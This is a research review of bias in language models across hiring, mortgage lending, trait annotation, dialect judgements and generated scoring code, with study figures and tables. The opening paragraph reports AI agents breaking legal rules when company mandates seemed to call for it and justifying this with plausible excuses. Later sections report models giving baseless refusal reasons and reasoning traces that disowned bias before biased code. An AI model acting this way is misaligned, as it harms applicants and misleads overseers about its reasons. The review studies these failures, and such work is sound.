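HireWatch shows that the policy and insurance memos had larger effects than the personal requests, but it doesn't explain why. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that models respond more strongly to instructions presented as organisational mandates. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which tested whether AI agents comply with regulations, offers a conjecture about what happens inside the models. Post-training teaches a model both to be helpful and to respect certain limits, and a sign of what the company wants may strengthen the tendency to help until it outweighs the tendency to respect the legal limit. Each time, the agents in that study justified breaking the rule with something plausible from their context.

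If this explanation is correct, a policy or an insurance requirement would be particularly effective because it makes the unlawful question look like part of the job. A manager's curiosity about someone's home life gives the model less reason to think the question is necessary. A model that reasons longer has more opportunity to work out how to satisfy the policy, so the results with reasoning are compatible with this explanation, but they do not confirm it.

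The memos differed in specificity as well as authority. The company policy listed several topics and told the model to choose questions that covered them. When the model chose from a fixed list, the unlawful questions were often the closest match to those topics. The personal requests mentioned similar topics but in looser terms. The policy may therefore have worked better because it was more specific, not because it was official.

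The senior executive's memo had the smallest effect, which is surprising if authority matters. Most versions of the memo mentioned hiring rules or guidelines, if only to ask the model to look beyond them, which may have acted as an accidental legal reminder. A fairer test would attribute the same list of topics to a manager, an executive, a company policy and an insurer in turn, without mentioning hiring rules.

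## Loan decisions and the reasons given for refusals

US lenders that refuse credit have to give specific reasons, whereas employers can usually turn an applicant down without saying why. A model that helps with mortgage decisions may therefore have to give reasons as well as a decision, and both can vary with the applicant's group.

### What a mortgage request contains

A model given a mortgage request has to judge, as an underwriter would, whether the applicant is likely to repay. The request usually gives the applicant's income, the size of the loan and up to three measures of risk. The credit score summarises how the applicant has handled past debts. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of income that goes to debt payments. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan as a share of the property's value, so a larger deposit lowers it. Researchers can take most of these figures from real applications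 because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many US lenders to report them, but the public records omit credit scores.

Lenders must also ask applicants for their race and ethnicity and report the answers, as Lewis-Faupel and Tenev explain in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024). They are not allowed to use those answers in the decision, so race normally enters through a proxy such as a name or an address. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose model relies heavily on zip code, a strong proxy for race. The paper argues that the law requires the lender to switch to a less discriminatory model if the costs are comparable.

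Arguments based on disparate impact are now harder to make under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, published in April 2026 and in effect since July 21, takes the position that the Act does not authorise such claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree.

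Real lenders refuse Black applicants more often than White ones, but much of that gap reflects differences in finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* attributes most of the gap to measurable risk, and attributes at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points to risk factors missing from the data. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also found a smaller gap among applicants with similar finances, but calculated that even a missing factor as informative as the credit score could not explain the remaining gap. Matched pairs avoid this dispute because both versions of an application have the same finances.

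### Early tests that stated the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real loan applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for every combination of two races and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). In April 2024, they gave the 6,000 versions to GPT-4 Turbo and asked it to approve or refuse each loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

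GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and set their interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Describing an applicant as Black instead of White reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points. The approval gap widened to 13.3 percentage points at a credit score of about 654. With an average loan, a Black borrower with that score would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

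All eight models in the study recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval gaps were less consistent, partly because two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus gave usable answers for nearly all White applicants but for only 74% of Black applicants. A researcher who counted only the answered requests would miss this difference.

Weaker cues of race had smaller effects. When a name signalled race, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 1.3 percentage points less often and charged them 10 basis points more in interest. When the researchers instead varied the city, comparing those with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state, interest rates were 6 basis points higher in the cities with the highest shares, and approvals did not differ significantly.

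The higher interest rates do not seem to reflect a higher risk of default. In a later presentation of the study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report that Black and White borrowers fell behind about equally often on 1,000 approved loans with real credit scores, although the data would also fit a difference of several percentage points in either direction. After adjustment for credit risk, GPT-4 Turbo's interest rates did not differ significantly between the groups when the request omitted race, but were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers when it included race.

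*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open-weight models, current in July 2024, on 197 simulated applicants. A short request gave only race and credit score, and a longer one added income, loan amount and the two ratios. The table shows the average difference in interest rates, in basis points. Positive figures mean the model set higher rates for Black applicants.

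| Model | Short request | Fuller request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 |
| Mistral 7B | +20 | +14 |
| Command R | −97 | +23 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 |

Command R gave Black applicants interest rates almost a full percentage point lower when the request omitted their finances, but higher rates when it included them. Adding the financial details narrowed the gap in two models and widened it in two others. With those details included, four of the five gaps were larger than the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study had found among real lenders after adjusting for similar details.

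With the short request, Mistral was more likely to approve Black applicants with poor credit than White applicants with poor credit, but it charged the Black applicants higher interest rates. The hiring tests showed a similar difference between interview and pay decisions.

The researchers also replaced race with a university, either Howard or Brigham Young. With the fuller request, all five models charged the Howard graduates 1 to 16 basis points more. Brigham Young's students are almost all members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, so the university signals religion as well as race.

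Evidence on sex is more limited. Bowen and colleagues found no significant gap between men and women. *MASCA* (2025) reports that a credit-assessment system with several model agents changed its decision for 14 of 115 applicants when only their sex changed, but the sample is small.

### Newer tests that vary only the name

More recent experiments that vary applicants' names have found little or no racial gap in lending decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications to Gemma 3 12B. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White applicant and 10 the Black applicant. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also showed no significant gap.

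*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) found no significant lending gap in Llama 3.1 8B or Claude Haiku, but it used only 12 sets of matched applications and could have missed a modest gap. Vohra and Ravikiran tested larger models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 12 consumer credit files. Approval rates did not differ significantly between groups. Files with Black names scored 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale than files with White names, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

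### The same finances in two neighbourhoods

A lender can hide an applicant's name from a model, but it needs the property's location to value the property. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neighbourhood's racial makeup affects a model's loan decisions. They began with real home loan applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas refused in 2023. All came from census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) that were at least half Black, at least half Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. The researchers matched each application with a tract in the same metropolitan area that had a similar income level and was at least 70% White, which produced 8,373 pairs.

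Each request gave the applicant's income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, followed by the tract's relative income and the percentage of its residents who belonged to minorities. Only the two tract figures differed within a pair. The model had to approve or deny the loan and, for a denial, choose from the nine standard reasons lenders report to the government.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B refused the minority-tract version significantly more often than the White-tract version in all 15 combinations of state and group, by an average of 12.0 percentage points. Its largest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the Hispanic-tract versions and 34.0% of the White-tract ones. The average gap was 8.8 points for Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of the same model with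 further training in finance, 4.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.6 points for Mistral 7B.

Three of the models responded to the neighbourhood figures, but these results probably overstate the gap in ordinary lending. The request listed the minority percentage among the application details, which may have suggested that it was relevant. Agarwal and colleagues call the percentage a proxy because it does not give the applicant's own race, but it is much more explicit than an address, from which a model would have to infer the neighbourhood's makeup.

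The choice of applications may also have enlarged the gap. Lenders had already refused all of them, so the sample probably contained many weak or borderline cases, where a small influence can change the decision. A sample of all applicants would include many more easy approvals, since lenders refused only 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants for comparable loans in 2023.

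The request also lacked a credit score, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. They did not test the larger commercial models that a lender would be more likely to use. The newer experiments with names don't show how those models would respond to neighbourhoods, because a model can respond to one cue and not another. Llama 3.1 8B treated Black and White names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test but had the largest neighbourhood gap in this one. Post-training may have taught it to disregard signs of an individual's race but not the racial makeup of an area, though the two requests also differed in other ways, including whether they gave a credit score.

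### Extra reasons for refusal

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the reasons in pairs where the model had refused both versions. All four models usually gave more reasons for the minority-tract version. Mistral, which had almost no gap in its decisions, showed the largest difference. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it averaged 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions and 7.7% of the White-tract versions. These percentages come from fewer than 80 pairs because Mistral approved most applications in that group.

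Some of the added reasons had no basis in the request. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 52.6% of the versions in Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of the matching versions in White tracts, but the request contained no credit history. Qwen more often called the minority-tract version incomplete, although both versions contained the same fields. Llama 3.1 cited collateral, the property that secures the loan, for 39.7% of the versions in Hispanic tracts in New York and 25.4% of the matching versions in White tracts, although the loan-to-value ratios were identical.

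Applicants use these reasons to decide what to change before applying again. Someone refused for a high debt-to-income ratio can pay off a debt or ask for a smaller loan, and someone refused for missing documents can supply them. A false reason may lead an applicant to work on their credit record when it wasn't the problem. "Other" gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute. Federal rules require lenders to state specific, principal reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues consider an unexplained "Other" close to a violation.

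The models' reasons also often differed from those of the lenders that had refused the same applications. On average, only 21% to 40% of all the reasons that either the model or the lender gave were given by both. For three models, the overlap was slightly smaller for the minority-tract version, so most of the added reasons were not ones the lender had cited.

The stated reasons may not show why a model refused a loan. The model had to give its decision before its reasons, so it may have chosen reasons to fit the decision. The list of reasons also had no entry for the neighbourhood. If a model refused only the minority-tract version of an application, the tract figures had changed the decision, and "Other" was arguably the most accurate reason available.

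### Anti-bias instructions that widened the gap

The researchers repeated the test with three instructions. The first told the model to use only the financial details and ignore the neighbourhood. The second told it to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate. The third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that it would be illegal to let neighbourhood demographics influence a decision. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused the minority-tract version, averaged over the 15 combinations.

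| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Obey the law | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved its gap, but no instruction narrowed the gap in all four models. The examiner role widened the gap in three of the four. Some of the changes are small enough to be noise.

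The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Without an instruction, the models chose "Other" significantly more often for the minority-tract version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The count rose to 35 when the models were told to obey the law and to 29 when they were given the examiner role, but fell to 15 when they were told to ignore the neighbourhood. With that last instruction, however, Llama 3.1 began to cite credit history more often for minority-tract versions in 10 of its 15 combinations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that such instructions may draw a model's attention to demographics without stopping it from using them.

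Bowen and colleagues had much better results with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap. Cook and Kazinnik warn that such instructions may mask a bias that remains in the model.

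The two experiments differed in the model, the cue and the position of the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues put their instruction in the system message, which holds general instructions and precedes the request. They also used one chat format for all four models, although Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen were trained to follow instructions in other formats. They acknowledge that this can change how much weight a model gives to the system message, so part of the failure may come from the formatting.

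## Judgements of character and risk from text

Users sometimes ask a model only for a judgement about a person, which affects that person only if someone later uses it in a decision. An employer may ask whether the writer of a cover letter seems self-disciplined, or a moderator whether the author of a post seems dangerous. Researchers use the term *text annotation* when a model labels many texts for attributes such as sentiment, personality or toxicity. Commercial hiring software also includes personality prediction, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*.

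### More hireable but less disciplined

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 211 short self-introductions between January and March 2026. In one, the speaker gives a first name and adds, "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." In each matched pair of texts, one name was typical of White people and the other of one of four minority groups. For each text, the model answered yes or no to one of 39 questions about the person, such as whether they were hireable, warm or lazy.

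The table shows how many percentage points more often the models answered "yes" for minority names than for White names, averaged over all 19 models. The number in brackets is how many models had a statistically significant gap.

| Judgement | Arab names | Asian names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +7.6 (12) | +3.0 (2) | +3.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) |
| Self-disciplined | −2.6 (0) | −3.1 (1) | −6.0 (7) | −2.8 (0) |
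| Poor | +1.2 (1) | +0.5 (1) | +0.5 (1) | +2.2 (1) |

All 19 models rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable on average, but 18 of them rated each group as less self-disciplined. Most models also followed familiar stereotypes in rating people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident and less likely to be leaders, and people with Black names as slightly more aggressive and gossipy.

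Most of these gaps are small, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Törnberg relies partly on how often the models agreed on the direction of a gap. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models saw the same texts and names, and any oddity in the names could have pushed them all the same way. The list for Black women includes Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which may suggest an older person, and the Arab list includes Arlene and Rajesh.

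The introductions also contain almost nothing relevant to employment or character. A model that has to answer yes or no about self-discipline from two sentences about a quiet life has little information besides the name. The gaps might be smaller if the introductions included a full work history.

### Did post-training correct only the hiring question?

Törnberg suggests that developers used post-training to correct hiring judgements, which outsiders audit most. Anyone can compare the hiring scores a model gives Emily and Lakisha, and hiring discrimination based on names attracts much public attention. Few people check whether the model rates Lakisha as less disciplined. On this account, post-training overcorrected the hiring judgements and left the other stereotypes largely intact.

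A second experiment in the same study fits this explanation. Törnberg rewrote 15 introductions in African American English, using features such as "ain't" and the omission of "is", without changing the content. The models rated the speaker as hireable 30.5 percentage points less often than in the standard English version. They judged the tone professional 77.4 points less often and the speaker educated 68.8 points less often. All 19 models rated the dialect version lower on all three questions. If post-training had taught the models to protect Black applicants in general, it should have reduced the hiring penalty for dialect too.

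But the study did not test the explanation, because it did not compare any model before and after post-training. Some of its results also fit the explanation poorly. Audits of hiring discrimination have concentrated on Black names, yet the hiring advantage for Black names was less than half that for Arab names and not significant in any single model. Hispanic names had no hiring advantage. The favourable judgements also went beyond hireability, since 17 of the 19 models rated people with Arab, Asian and Hispanic names as more intelligent. The contrast between names and dialect is also hard to interpret, because the dialect versions changed the grammar of the whole text, while the name versions changed one word.

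### The first evidence that dialect alone changes decisions

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that dialect can change a model's decisions when the prompt never mentions race. The researchers adapted the *matched guise* technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English and standard English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". They then had the models complete a sentence about the kind of person who would say this, and compared the probabilities of different completions.

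They used the paired tweets that Kondapally and colleagues later used for their trait ratings. They also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things. The main results combine both sets, so differences in topic may have affected the exact figures, though the researchers report that the two sets gave consistent results.

The 12 models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked them to match the writers to occupations, the jobs they most strongly associated with standard English included professor, psychologist and economist, while those for African American English included cook, soldier and guard. Occupations that the models associated more strongly with African American English tended to have lower prestige, although this association explained only about a fifth of the variation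 in prestige.

The researchers also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. In trials for first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The differences show that the models responded to dialect, but the rates do not predict real verdicts, because no court would decide a case on a tweet alone. Ten of the 12 models were also older systems trained without human feedback, a form of post-training in which people's ratings guide the model.

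The researchers repeated the test with deliberately garbled text and with other dialects, including Appalachian English. Neither produced the same pattern, so poor spelling or a general bias against dialects could not fully explain the results. Larger models processed African American English better but associated its speakers with more negative stereotypes.

Comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5 bears directly on Törnberg's explanation, because only GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback. The researchers rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When only dialect indicated the group, the average hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Training with human feedback therefore seems to have improved the answers about race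 that a developer would be most likely to check. But this is a single pair of models, which may have differed in other ways. The comparison also doesn't explain why the same name would raise a rating of hireability and lower one of self-discipline.

### German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated 350 Wikipedia passages from dialect into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, then compared the writer of the dialect passage with the writer of the standard German version.

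The researchers adapted the two tests Bai and colleagues had used. In the association task, the models assigned each adjective in a list to one of the writers. In the decision task, they chose, for example, which writer should visit the stall for psychiatrists at a job fair and which should visit the stall for farmworkers. The researchers scored a stereotypical choice as +1 and the opposite choice as −1, so an unbiased model would average 0. In decisions related to education, GPT-5 Mini averaged 0.91 when it saw only the two passages, so it made the stereotypical choice more than 95% of the time.

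The bias appeared in nearly every combination of model and trait. Larger models were generally more biased than smaller ones from the same family. When the researchers replaced the dialect passage with standard German full of random errors, the models usually showed less bias, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the bias.

Telling the model that a person writes in dialect usually produced a larger bias than showing it a dialect passage. In the decision task, this was true of 88% of the significant differences between the two methods. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for race, with far more positive stereotypes when the prompt named African Americans. Bui and colleagues note that developers' safety work often focuses on racism and sexism and overlooks dialect. If so, training may have reduced biased responses to the word "Black" without doing the same for "Bavarian".

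The near-total splits in this study probably overstate the bias a German applicant would face if judged alone, since the models always had to choose between two people and comparison can amplify dialect bias. Some choices, such as recommending a home in the countryside, also do the person little harm. Germans mostly speak their dialects rather than write them, so few job applications would resemble a Wikipedia article in Bavarian.

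### Other judgements of writing and speech

The effect extends beyond traits and jobs to sentiment labels. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models assigned the same sentiment to posts in African American English and their standard English versions. To rule out translation as the cause, the researchers also translated the standard versions back into African American English and kept only the posts whose label stayed the same after both translations. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts still received a different label in standard English.

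Differences in spoken English may matter too. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to score interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 UK job seekers, after replacing names and places with placeholders. The Indian transcripts scored lower on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to signal a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect. However, the two groups gave different answers, and experience could account for part of the gap, because the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older.

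The effects can be much smaller when a text contains facts that should determine the decision. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had language models rewrite real complaints to US financial companies in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, levels of education, social classes and places. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a system called Jev then decided whether the customer should receive money, some other remedy or nothing. They chose money slightly more often for complaints whose style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer, but no gap exceeded 0.5 percentage points. Adding or removing relevant facts changed the decisions at least 49 times as much as style did.

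Two versions of the same complaint still led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, so individual customers could be unlucky. Most of that variation was unrelated to the group the writing style suggested.

Priest's results do not contradict the dialect studies. The complaints varied in education and class rather than race, and their styles may have been weaker cues than African American English. The prompt also stated that companies had paid money in only about 3% of past cases, which left less room for a gap between styles. But the difference in results suggests that gaps found with tweets and two-sentence introductions poorly predict gaps in decisions based on detailed evidence.

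### From a trait rating to a decision

A rating can carry a bias into a later decision even if the decision-maker never learns the person's group. Suppose a model rates 50% of White-named applicants and 44% of otherwise identical Black-named applicants as self-disciplined, a gap as large as the average that Törnberg found. A manager who sees the ratings but not the names interviews 60% of the applicants rated as disciplined and 20% of the others. The interview rates are then 40% for White-named applicants and 37.6% for Black-named ones. In general:

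decision gap = rating gap × (interview rate with a "yes" rating − interview rate with a "no" rating)

Here, that is −6 × 0.4 = −2.4 percentage points. The manager treats everyone with the same rating alike, so a matched-pair test that held the rating fixed would find no discrimination in the manager's decisions, even though the rating has become a proxy for the name. To detect this, a test has to change the name before the model produces the rating and then follow both versions through to the interview decision. That is harder when the rating and the decision come from different companies' products.

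Researchers have measured parts of this route, but no published study appears to have fed ratings of traits such as self-discipline into a separate decision and measured the resulting gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate a name with a group's status also favour that name in decisions. Given Chilean surnames, eight models divided 100 points between possible answers about the person's university and school. Seven of them gave significantly more points to high-status answers for elite surnames than for common ones, and in Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 points. The models also scored matched profiles for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. In these scores, Gemini's difference between elite and common surnames was practically zero, and no model clearly favoured elite names.

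Across the eight models, the strength of the association was only weakly correlated with the gap in decisions (r = 0.20), though eight models are too few to rule out a stronger relationship. Similarly, the models in the German study tended to assign unfriendly adjectives to dialect writers but treated the same writers as the friendlier ones in decisions. A biased trait rating therefore does not prove that the same model would make a biased decision. But the models in the Chilean test never received their own guesses about status as evidence. If a hiring system stored such a guess in an applicant's file, the next model or manager would have a reason to use it.

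In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) passed one model's assessment of an applicant to another model. They had four models summarise artificial résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Each summary had three sentences reporting facts from the résumé and a fourth assessing how well the applicant's experience suited the job. The summaries almost never contained the name, so any effect of the name on the next model had to come through the wording.

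Gemma and GPT-4o-mini then scored the applicants' fit from 1 to 10, using the résumé with the name, the whole summary or only the summary's fourth sentence. Scores based on the résumé differed systematically between racial and gender groups. With only the fourth sentence, GPT-4o-mini's scores no longer differed significantly between groups, but they varied more when the name changed. Its highest and lowest scores for the same applicant under eight names differed by at least two points in 14.0% of cases with only the fourth sentence, 5.9% with the whole summary and 5.4% with the résumé.

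The assessment made the score less stable but did not pass on a consistent disadvantage for any group, so an auditor who compared only group averages would have missed the effect. Names were not the main source of the instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the tone of the fourth sentence, rerunning the same request did too.

However, a consistent gap in one model's text can carry over into another model's score. In the Bocconi experiment, where models wrote résumés and then scored them, their wording for women contributed to lower scores in male-dominated occupations. Those models wrote whole résumés and could emphasise different qualities for men and women, whereas the summaries had a fixed format and only one sentence of assessment. A one-word rating would prevent differences in tone, but it would also omit the evidence that might lead the next reader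 to question the rating.

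## Decision rules written as code

A user can also ask a model to write a program that makes the judgements, such as a function that scores job applicants or ranks patients by priority. If the program deducts a point for being female, every woman who applies loses that point, whereas a model that judges applicants one at a time may treat only some of them differently because of their sex.

### What counts as a biased program

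Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Unveiled*, define *code bias* by the same logic as a matched pair. Let f be the program, np a person's other attributes, and p and p′ two values of one protected attribute, such as male and female. The program is biased if

f(np, p) ≠ f(np, p′)

The output changes when only the protected attribute changes. As with other matched-pair tests, a program can pass and still use a proxy such as a postcode.

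Suppose a recruiter asks for a function that scores engineers, and it contains these two lines:

```
if applicant.gender == "female":
    score += 1
```

The program is biased in favour of women because it gives a woman one point more than a man with the same record. The *bias rate* is the share of a model's programs that are biased. If a model writes ten programs and four are biased, its bias rate is 0.40.

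Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, also calculate *preference entropy*, which measures how evenly a program distributes points between groups. They convert each group's points into a share pᵢ of the total. With K groups,

preference entropy = −(1 / ln K) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A value of 1 means equal shares, and a value near 0 means one group gets almost everything. In the example, men get 0 points and women get 1. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the researchers add a small constant to both scores when either score is 0. With a constant of 0.01, the shares are about 0.01 and 0.99, and the preference entropy is 0.08.

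A program that gave men two points and women three would give women the same one-point lead, but its shares would be 0.4 and 0.6 and its preference entropy 0.97. Preference entropy therefore depends on how the model writes a rule as well as on what the rule does to applicants. Neither measure shows which sex is favoured, since both would be the same if the two lines favoured men.

### From loaded prompts to neutral tasks

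Research on this problem began with *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models two complete functions, one for finding bad cars and one for finding delicious apples, followed by the first line of a third, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. One model, InCoder, completed that function with a rule that selected Hispanic people. Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, produced biased code 82.64% of the time, according to a classifier the researchers trained. Larger models had higher rates, with CodeGen's rising from 9.36% at 350 million parameters to 62.65% at 6.1 billion.

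These prompts almost determined the result, because a function with that name and that input has to select people by ethnicity. Codex's rate was nearly the same with randomly chosen positive adjectives (82.38%) as with negative ones (81.90%), which suggests that it was mainly continuing a pattern. The smallest models may have had low rates partly because they were worse at continuing the pattern.

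Ling and colleagues replaced the loaded wording with 343 neutral tasks, such as deciding whether someone is suitable for journalism or eligible for a benefit. Their software runs each finished program on invented people who differ in one attribute and compares the results. In one example, the program accepted people with a journalism degree unless they were transgender.

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports bias rates on these tasks for four older models, from 28.34% for CodeLlama 70B to 60.58% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The totals include rules based on education and employment status, which US discrimination law does not generally protect. The rates for gender alone ranged from 5.25% to 20.93%, and those for race from 4.31% to 19.42%. Among racial groups, programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo favoured Black people most, while those written by Google's codechat-bison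 favoured White people most.

In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, an example function that scores people on relevant attributes only, then the start of a new function whose description lists both relevant and protected attributes. The models showed less bias on sex and race than on age, family income and parents' education. All 11 gave college applicants more points for having parents with advanced degrees.

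Some of the biased rules were meant to help a group. For occupations dominated by men, code from the GPT models sometimes gave women extra points, with the stated aim of promoting diversity. Bias was stronger when the models wrote test cases, which are invented people used to check that a function works. When the test case was a person at high risk of HIV, the models often made that person a Black man.

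### Programs written after reasoning

Sun and colleagues used the FairCoder tasks to test whether models write fairer code when they reason first. The tasks cover hiring for 540 occupations, admission to 320 college majors and priority for 95 medical treatments. Nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters wrote programs both directly and after a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. The researchers told models without built-in reasoning to think step by step. No prompt mentioned fairness.

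With reasoning, the average bias rate fell from 0.64 to 0.40. It fell from 0.42 to 0.25 for hiring, from 0.64 to 0.37 for college admission and from 0.81 to 0.54 for medical treatment. Preference entropy barely changed, so reasoning made biased rules less common without making them milder. Code quality fell from 0.72 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, as measured by PyLint, which checks programs for likely errors and poor style. The table shows six of the nine models.

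| Model | Bias rate, direct | Bias rate, with reasoning | Quality, direct | Quality, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The three models whose bias rates fell most also lost the most quality. Among the other six, the average bias rate fell only from 0.60 to 0.52. The researchers detected bias by searching each program for scoring rules that depend on a protected attribute, so a program too broken to contain any scoring rule could count as unbiased. Part of the drop in bias may therefore come from models failing to write working programs. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that step-by-step reasoning shifts the models' focus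 from correctness to fairness.

Rabbi and colleagues found the opposite effect in two of their four models. When they told the models to think step by step and consider fairness, the bias rate rose from 60.58% to 72.65% for GPT-3.5-turbo and from 40.06% to 55.51% for codechat-bison. It changed little for the other two. They calculated these rates using only programs that ran, so broken code could not lower them. The two studies also used different models, tasks and instructions, and no experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

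Sun and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label the reasoning traces as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched human labels for 82% of a sample of 216 traces. Biased traces led to biased code much more often than unbiased ones, but some programs were biased even when the trace was not. In one trace, the model wrote that it should not disadvantage certain groups, then wrote a rule that gave a point to applicants who were male or from a minority. Karvonen and Marks similarly found racial gaps in hiring decisions whose written reasons never mentioned race.

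### Protected attributes supplied by the prompt

The main objection to these benchmarks is that the prompt lists sex or race among the program's inputs, which encourages the model to use them. In FairCoder, the example function awards or deducts points for every attribute in its description, so a model that follows the example closely will also award or deduct points for sex.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) tested how much the instructions given to a model affect bias in the code it writes. GPT-4o wrote functions that classify people as good or bad credit risks, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 people from a German data set, changing only each person's sex. They called a function biased if the change altered the result for more than 10% of people, a threshold they admit has no firm theoretical basis.

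When the prompt required the model to use every attribute, 62% of the functions were biased. The rate fell to 21% when the model could choose which attributes were essential, and to 1% when it first had to describe what a credit decision requires. No functions were biased when the prompt labeled sex as a protected attribute. For this task, most of the bias came from how the prompt presented the attributes.

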